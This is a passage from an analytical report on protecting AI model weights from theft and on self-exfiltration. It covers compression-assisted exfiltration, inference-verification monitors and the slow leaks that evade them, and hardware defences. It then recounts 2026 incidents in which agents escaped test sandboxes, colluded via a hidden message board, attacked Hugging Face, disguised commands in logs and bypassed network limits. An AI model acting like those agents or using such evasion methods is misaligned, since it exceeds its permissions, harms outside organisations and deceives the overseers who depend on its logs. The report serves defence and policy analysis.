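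At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 4 fills 2.1 terabytes, or 2,100 gigabytes. If a thief could send out 24 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft would take

2,100 ÷ 24 = 87.5 days,

or about 88. If the thief first compressed the file sixteenfold, it would take

87.5 ÷ 16 ≈ 5.5 days.

A longer theft gives the defenders more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At the paper's value of 0.1% for *p*, the thief in the example would succeed 92% of the time over 88 days without compression and more than 99% of the time over 5.5 days with it, so neither the cap nor the compression would matter much. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, those success rates would be about 1% and 75%. A cap therefore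 helps a developer most if it watches its traffic closely, but such a developer also loses the most protection when the thief compresses the model.

### How far can a thief compress a model?

Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs well and quickly, but a thief can accept a file that works badly at first and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They compressed it from its usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing would score about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

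They call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to fourteen. At that ratio the theft in the example would take 6.3 days.

A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, and by five points even at 3 bits. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, which may explain some of the damage. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals and did not test it on any task.

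Sixteenfold compression of a trillion-parameter model is therefore an extrapolation from results on a very small model. It has some support, because larger models seemed easier to compress by the same measure of closeness. A thief could also accept less compression. Unsloth's 233-gigabyte version of Large 4 would take just under ten days to copy out at 24 gigabytes a day.

Brown and colleagues assessed three defences, two of which are meant to hinder theft. One trains the model so that its weights resemble each other less and compress poorly. This made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, which would lengthen the theft from 5.5 days to six at most. In the other, called a "moving target", the server regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found an easy way to undo this for a single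 layer, but rebuilding a whole model proved much harder. The third defence, a watermark, helps only after a theft.

### Why the cap cannot be very low

A developer can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a cap alone would delay a thief by roughly one day. A commenter on the post objected, surely rightly, that a thief who used the whole capacity would make every customer's request fail for 24 hours, and that someone would notice. To avoid notice, the thief could use only the spare capacity that the developer keeps for busy periods, plus whatever they could hide inside normal answers.

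This allowance depends heavily on what the service produces. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. By their figures, a text-only service would leak about 0.6 gigabytes a day, rising to about 31 gigabytes if each account also received one picture a day. The 24 gigabytes in the example is plausible for a service that produces pictures, but forty times too high for a text-only service. Developers can take advantage of this difference by running image and voice programs on separate machines, with only a narrow connection to the servers that hold the language model.

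Developers can also inspect a model's output text before it leaves their servers, or compress it so that they can set a lower cap on outgoing data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. If only one gigabyte a day escaped the filter, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to copy out. But a careful thief can hide data in text that reads naturally.

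*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter check, in which a trusted machine runs the same request again with the same random settings and compares the two answers. Hiding data in an answer changes some of its words. Honest answers also differ a little, because chips round their calculations slightly differently from one run to the next, so the check has to allow for that. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic, so a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days.

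Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr retested that check on four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026). They set it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, and it raised false alarms in at least 98% of the simulated streams of normal traffic. It also missed every attacker who did not know the random settings. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If the check wrongly flags one token in 10,000, 250 answers of 500 tokens each will produce about a dozen. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine evidence from many answers, so the retest shows only that one simple way of using the method fails.

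The new monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. In the tests, it raised no false alarms and caught every attacker who didn't know the random settings, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the settings and leaked very slowly often escaped. On one model, the monitor caught none of these attackers within 250 answers.

Those slow leaks carried a few hundredths of a bit per token. For a server sending out a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, a leak of 0.03 bits per token would release just under one gigabyte a day. At that rate, 2.1 terabytes would take about six years to leak, or between four and five months if compressed sixteenfold. A password or an encryption key would leak almost immediately. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that no monitor can close this route completely, because a server has to answer its customers.

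None of this stops an employee who leaves with a drive in a bag, which is a job for guards and locked server racks.

### Encrypted processing on the chip

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights. The processor creates an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer cannot read, including the software a cloud company uses to run the machine. The hardware also produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The developer checks this report before releasing the key to the weights. If someone at the cloud company had altered the software, the report would not match the version the developer expected, and the developer would withhold the key.

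Nvidia has extended this protection from ordinary processors to its AI chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chip and between AI chips. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing into their services. Most of this work concerns inference, although a training run handles equally sensitive files.

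Estimates of the slowdown from this protection vary. *πCreds* (2026) says that many language-model workloads slow down very little, because the delay comes mostly from moving data between the processor and the AI chip. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the slowdown at 10% to 20% and says that most inference still runs without this protection.

Its main weakness is that it protects poorly against a thief with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that manufacturers have traded some resistance to physical attack for speed. Researchers have already extracted a processor's secret signing key by attaching a device to its memory connection, according to *πCreds*. An attacker with that key could forge the report on which the arrangement depends. Jain and colleagues add that the weights are unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory,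 where the hardware controls only which programs may read them.

Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against a cloud provider's remote administrators and other customers on the same machines, but a poor one against an intelligence officer who has a few hours alone with the server. It also doesn't detect flaws in the approved software. If weights can leak through such a flaw, attestation will only confirm that the flawed version is running.

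### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues want to go further and put the weights in a "secure weight module", a single tamper-resistant case that would store them and do all the calculations. Confidential computing relies on dozens of hardware and software components, and a fault in any of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to respond to a prompt. The weights would sit in memory that the owner can write only once, and fixed wiring would keep them away from the part of the chip that handles answers. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets.

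Banks already keep encryption keys in sealed devices of this kind, but those contain fairly simple chips. The module would need the power of a full AI chip and would have to handle its heat and enormous memory traffic. Nobody has built one, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop a casing that could resist attack by a state. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

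Even a perfect module would leave two gaps. Thieves could still collect the model's answers and use them to train another model, a method called distillation, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem. A module built only for inference also wouldn't protect an unfinished model, because researchers still need to change its weights. Unfinished models would therefore stay on more ordinary hardware in the months before release, when a leak matters most.

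### Scrambled memory

A developer that rents ordinary servers can add a cheaper protection now. AI software normally stores a model's weights in the chip's memory in long, orderly runs because this is simple and fast. An attacker who copies the raw contents of the memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and reassemble the model. The program *CloakLM* loads the layers in random order, scatters their pieces across the memory and moves them again from time to time. It also fills idle capacity on the chip's connection with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone using that connection to copy the memory.

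Jain and colleagues tested the defence on models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a memory copy, but not even 64 megabytes of a protected one. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The models answered users as quickly as before, although the 30-billion-parameter model took about 35 seconds longer to load.

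CloakLM works only while the server's own software can be trusted, because the server must keep track of where it put each piece, and an intruder who takes over its operating system can look up the arrangement. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They tested the program against adaptations of two published attacks, and an attack designed for CloakLM might sort the pieces much faster. The program makes most sense as an addition to confidential computing, since it reduces the exposure that remains while the weights are unencrypted in memory.

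### Tracing a leaked copy

Gekker and colleagues count model theft among the incidents for which existing response plans offer no clear remedy. Takedown notices remove some public copies of a stolen model, but not private ones.

A watermark can at least help trace a leaked model. The developer hides a code in each copy by making tiny changes to many of its weights. Brown and colleagues used a 128-bit code to record when and where a copy was made, and added it in a tenth of a second on one chip. They could still read the entire code after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. A developer that found a leaked copy would know from the code which data centre to investigate, and prosecutors would have better evidence.

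Brown and colleagues rate the watermark the most promising of their three defences, and they are probably right, given how little the other two achieved. But they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. Their own theft method would be a much harsher test, since it discards most of the detail in the weights and then retrains the model on over 800 times as many tokens. The developer also needs the stolen weights to read the watermark. This is easy when a copy appears on a public site, as the leaked Mistral model did in 2024, but a state that keeps its copy on a secret server will not give the developer access.

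### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering removes texts on a dangerous subject before pre-training begins, so the model never acquires knowledge that a thief could extract. This is more thorough than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge in its weights.

In the best-known test, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out biology text that could help with weapons, trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to add the missing abilities by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The tests used questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so they do not measure whether anyone could use the models to make a weapon.

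Three hundred million tokens is a lot compared with the few examples that can undo ordinary safety training, but it isn't much computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 7 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

A single modern AI chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the training in about nine hours. A well-equipped thief would have more trouble finding enough good text on the missing subject. A state with its own weapons scientists could write some of it, but an amateur probably could not.

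Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous document that someone pastes into the conversation. The result from *Deep Ignorance* doesn't carry over to every kind of model, as AISI's less durable results with protein models show. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can drop a few thousand papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model learns to attack software largely from the same material it needs for learning to write and repair software. Filtering is therefore least useful against hacking, the danger for which the evidence on leaked models is strongest.

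### Safeguards trained to resist removal

Other researchers have tried to make a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two well-known methods, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and SEAM. In each round of training, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack would achieve less. SEAM aims to ensure that an attacker who removes the refusals through fine-tuning also ruins the model.

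Simple attacks defeated both methods. A likely reason is that TAR prepares a model for the attacks its designers thought of, and a thief who has the weights can keep trying others.

*TamperBench* (2026), a larger study, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some of which included special defences, and likewise found that current defences of this type were "largely unsuccessful". It also says that earlier studies used such different attacks and measures that their results could not be compared. Early claims that a safeguard resists tampering therefore deserve little weight until other researchers have tried to break it. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering and one such safeguard, circuit-breaking, complement each other, so these methods may still be useful as an extra layer.

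### Approved hardware, scarce chips and faster repairs

People sometimes propose weights that run only on approved hardware. Weights are numbers and can't restrict which chips run them, so the restriction has to come from encryption. The developer would distribute the weights only in encrypted form and give the key only to chips that pass attestation. A stolen copy of the encrypted file would be unusable, but a thief who got the decrypted weights, from a chip's memory or a researcher's machine, could run them anywhere. The secure weight module is the most complete version of this proposal, so a strong form of it is as many years away as the module.

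Limits on access to chips affect every stolen model, whatever its form. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Cloud companies can also check who rents their servers and for what. These limits would hinder a gang that wanted to attack many targets at once, but not someone who needs one server for a week or a state that already owns thousands of chips. Tracking chips under a treaty would tighten these limits.

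Patching vulnerable systems faster is the most ordinary measure against hacking and probably the most useful. It works regardless of who has the model or how they got it. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released its fix for EternalBlue. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, about 26% are still exposed after 59 days. If they patch half every week, about 0.3% are. Patching can't cover undiscovered flaws or equipment that never gets updates. But governments and companies can start before any leak, and it would also protect them against open-weight models and ordinary criminals.

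The last column of the table describes each measure at its present stage, except for the secure weight module, where it gives the designers' aim.

| Measure | Before or after a leak | Maturity | Attacker it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits, two-person approval | Before | In use | A lone insider, or a hacker with one stolen account |
| Cap on outgoing data | Before | In early use | A remote intruder, if someone notices in time |
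| Repeating requests to check answers | Before | Tested on models up to 32 billion parameters | A remote intruder who hides large amounts of data in answers |
| Confidential computing | Before | On sale, but not yet standard | Cloud staff and other customers without physical access |
| Secure weight module | Before | Proposal, several years from production | Leading intelligence services, if it works as planned |
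| Scrambled memory (CloakLM) | Before | Research prototype | Someone who copies raw memory without controlling the server |
| Watermark in the weights | After | Research; nobody has shown that it survives deliberate removal | None, but it helps to identify the source |
| Filtered training data | After, if done before training | Tested on small models, mainly for biology | Amateurs who lack the missing knowledge |
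| Safeguards that resist fine-tuning | After | Research; most have failed independent tests | Casual users at most |
| Weights encrypted for approved chips | After | Parts exist; no strong complete system | A thief who gets only the encrypted file |
| Limits on access to chips | After | In use, with gaps | Groups that want to run many copies and own few chips |
| Faster repair of vulnerable systems | Both | Possible now, but uneven | Hackers who rely on flaws that already have a fix |

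## Can an AI system leave its developer's computers on its own?

In 2026 AI agents broke out of their test environments, attacked other companies and took control of servers they had not been assigned. Nobody has publicly documented a model copying its own weights out of a developer's systems, except in tests designed to see whether it could. A developer can end some of these events much more easily than others, though news reports tend to call them all "escapes".

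An agent that attacks an outside website is still running on its developer's chips. It sends commands over the network and reads the replies, so the developer can end the attack by stopping the model. An agent that takes over an outside server can run programs there, and some of these may keep working after the agent has stopped. But they are ordinary software, and the model itself is still on the developer's chips. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to outside computers. The developer could not shut down a copy running there by stopping the original. EU guidance for the most capable models already treats self-exfiltration as a security threat.

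### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could see the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

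The sandboxes failed. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board inside the company's systems to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

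From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Starting from one server, they gained control of parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. They had also taken over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base, which gave them computers that OpenAI had not provided.

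Impossible tasks seem to have started it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

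times as likely to come up as any other.

OpenAI mostly describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since OpenAI acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

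Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Some refused, and a few destroyed data to prevent others from moving private files, but this did not stop the attack.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, where agents had already gained administrator access to a cluster. The next day the two companies found that they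 were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have" prompted an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

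OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which one AI system reads another's chain of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so detecting this incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one.

### What the investigations did not establish

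METR's investigation was independent but narrow. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. OpenAI and METR had also agreed to leave out how training produced the behaviour, how far the intruders got and whether the planned fixes would work. The investigators could not question the internal model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the records, but it was not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

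Some of the records were also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found commands that an agent had disguised, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors use. Both can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. All the disguised commands METR found were small, obvious tests, but better disguises would be harder to find.

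After the incident, METR called for independent investigations to cover such gaps, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Neither OpenAI nor METR has reported that any weights left OpenAI. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that none did, because METR was not asked to judge the extent of the break-in. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the internal model's family and locked its weights away, a sensible precaution whether or not anyone had copied them. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use. A developer that can overlook one of its own copies for six days could also miss one made by an agent.

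### Anthropic's incidents

According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems. A few days later, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that a model, which the broadcaster identified as Mythos, had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

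*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes both companies' cases as escapes from internal testing. This is accurate, because the agents got out of the tests while the models stayed on the companies' machines. Neither company has said that weights left its systems in any of these cases. Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence that agents can defeat barriers, because people had set up the tests wrongly.

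### Could a model copy itself and keep running?

To keep running outside its developer's systems, a model would have to gain access to its weights, copy them out, obtain suitable hardware and avoid being shut down. It would also need money, since renting an eight-chip server at the $25 an hour assumed earlier costs $18,000 for a 30-day month (25 × 24 × 30).

AISI has tested these abilities separately. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, contains 20 groups of tasks in areas such as obtaining money and computers, copying out weights and setting up new copies. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. It could copy out weights despite simple security measures, but the models struggled to pass companies' identity checks on customers and to keep copies running reliably.

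In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI put the success rate on its self-replication tests at under 5% in 2023 and over 60% in 2025. It cautioned that these were simplified, controlled settings and that success in them did not mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions. One reason is that the steps have to work in sequence. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, its chance of completing all four would be

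0.6⁴ ≈ 13%.

That figure would be lower against real defenders and higher if the model could try repeatedly. The tests also measure whether a model can do something when told to, so they give little indication of whether it would try unprompted. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of that, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. However, the agents' reasoning was about test scores, and METR's account contains no sign that they wanted to survive outside OpenAI.

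AISI's figures predate the models of 2026, which are much better at hacking. Today's models would therefore probably score above 60% on the same tests, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement would carry over to the real world.

### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moving staff to security and safety work. According to its *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August.

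OpenAI also restricted its research systems' connections to the internet and put risky agents in stronger sandboxes. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI expects the people on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when staff saw the alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents that stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

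These measures did not contain every agent. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

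All these pauses were voluntary. The companies decided when to stop and when their safeguards were good enough to resume, and competitors did not have to wait.

### Why protection against thieves is not enough

RAND's security levels are designed to stop human attackers, and most of the measures keep people from reaching the weights. An AI agent starts inside the developer's network, often with permission to run programs, and the developer may be running thousands of others like it. An agent can do much of its potential damage without access to the weights. For example, it could break into another organization's servers even if the developer guarded its weights perfectly.

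Some protections work against both theft by spies and escape by AI agents. A cap on outgoing data slows copying by either, but someone still has to notice the copying before it finishes. Eight days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alarm at OpenAI that revealed the cause. At 24 gigabytes a day, the rate in the earlier example, a thief could have copied a compressed version of the 2.1-terabyte model in five and a half days. In eight days, the thief could have copied less than a tenth of the uncompressed model.

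Requiring approval from two people also helps, provided both are human. Copies of one model are not independent in the way that two employees are. For example, most of the agents on the message board joined the same attack within hours. However, OpenAI found that its review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. It ran that test afterward, when none of the agents could try to influence the reviewer.

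An AI system might also do serious harm without leaving its developer's computers. If it controlled enough machines in the developer's data centre, it could run unauthorised copies of itself there, using the weights and chips already in place. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this. The agents that gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster on 19 July had some of the access needed, though nobody has reported that they tried it. To prevent it, a developer has to know what is running on its own computers, and the measures against outside thieves only partly require this.

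## Which laws already require developers to guard their models?

The European Union directly requires developers to protect their most capable models from theft, though its law doesn't say how strong the protection must be. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. US federal policy is mostly voluntary, and China's AI rules are mainly about services offered to the public. None of these laws requires a particular RAND security level.

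### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires their developers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, this protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate, and the dangers include accidental leaks and model theft.

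A Code of Practice, written by independent experts in 2025, explains in more detail what "adequate" means. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance. Those who don't sign must demonstrate it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

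Signatories to the Code must name the attackers they intend to stop and take suitable measures against them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). These attackers must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. But the Code doesn't specify how skilled an insider developers must be able to stop, so a company that promises protection only against "basic" insider risk, as Anthropic does, could argue that it complies.

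The security association ASIS International lists four measures in the Code against insiders:

- background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes that reduce the risk of self-exfiltration
- checks of training data for tampering.

The sandboxes are on this list because the Code treats the model itself as a possible insider.

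A signatory must protect a model until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is reasonable, but it lets a competitor end the duty by publishing the weights of a more capable model. If open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by about half a year, the strict protection of a given model may not last much longer than that.

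The Commission's AI Office supervises all this. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the Office a Model Report that names the attackers the signatory aims to stop, describes its security measures and explains any departure from the Code's list. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives RAND's study of model weights as an example of guidance to compare those measures with. The signatory can't redact the report unless national security law requires it, so the Office can see details that developers withhold from the public. But the report is due only at release, after the months of internal use in which a theft could do the most harm, and the Office can allow up to 15 more business days.

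The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, get access to a model and order its recall, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is

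0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

For weight security, the power to demand information is probably the most useful of these, because the Commission can use it before anything goes wrong and can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. A recall would stop the developer from selling a closed model but would not affect a stolen copy.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The other two follow it closely and take effect on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its rules on securing model weights apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

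Mistral Large 4, with about 52 billion parameters in use at each step, illustrates the difference between the thresholds. To reach the EU threshold, at six operations per parameter for each token, Mistral would have had to train it on

10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 billion) ≈ 32 trillion tokens.

The California threshold would take 320 trillion, far more than any developer has reported using. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

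| Law | What the developer must protect | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Deadline for reporting stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The model and its physical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 5 days, for signatories |
| California, SB 53 | Unreleased weights, as its own framework describes | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |
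| New York, RAISE Act | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Independent auditors from 2028; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours, on the same condition |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but developers must follow their own frameworks and must not make materially false statements about doing so. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. For example, Meta's commitment to prevent theft where "commercially practicable" would be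 hard to violate.

SB 53 also doesn't define "unreleased". The word most naturally covers any weights the developer has not published, including those of a closed model already on sale. But elsewhere the law requires a "release date" for every model offered to the public, even through an API. A developer could argue that its duty ends on that date, though the weights are still worth stealing.

Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue doesn't need a framework. It must still report serious incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

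The state laws are weakest on reporting thefts. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer would normally not have to report the theft to California. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

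New York weakened its law in a similar way. The original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, required developers to report unauthorised access to weights if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead requires a report only if the access results in injury, as California's law does. New York's 72-hour deadline, though shorter than California's, is therefore of little use for most thefts.

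These laws could cover self-exfiltration more easily than theft by a person. All three count it as a separate type of incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The rule doesn't apply if a test was designed to bring out the deception, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover an escape from a hacking test.

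New York's regulator may be able to make the duty on weights more specific. The state's law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules under the Act, has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department could require developers to state which attackers they expect to stop. It is less clear whether it could also demand a minimum level of protection, since the Act requires only a description.

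Illinois has the best way to check a developer's claims. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which the other two states don't require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final law still requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights.

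An auditor could therefore discover that a company had promised two-person approval for access to weights and then let engineers skip it. But the audit measures compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company with weak promises could still pass.

### Federal policy

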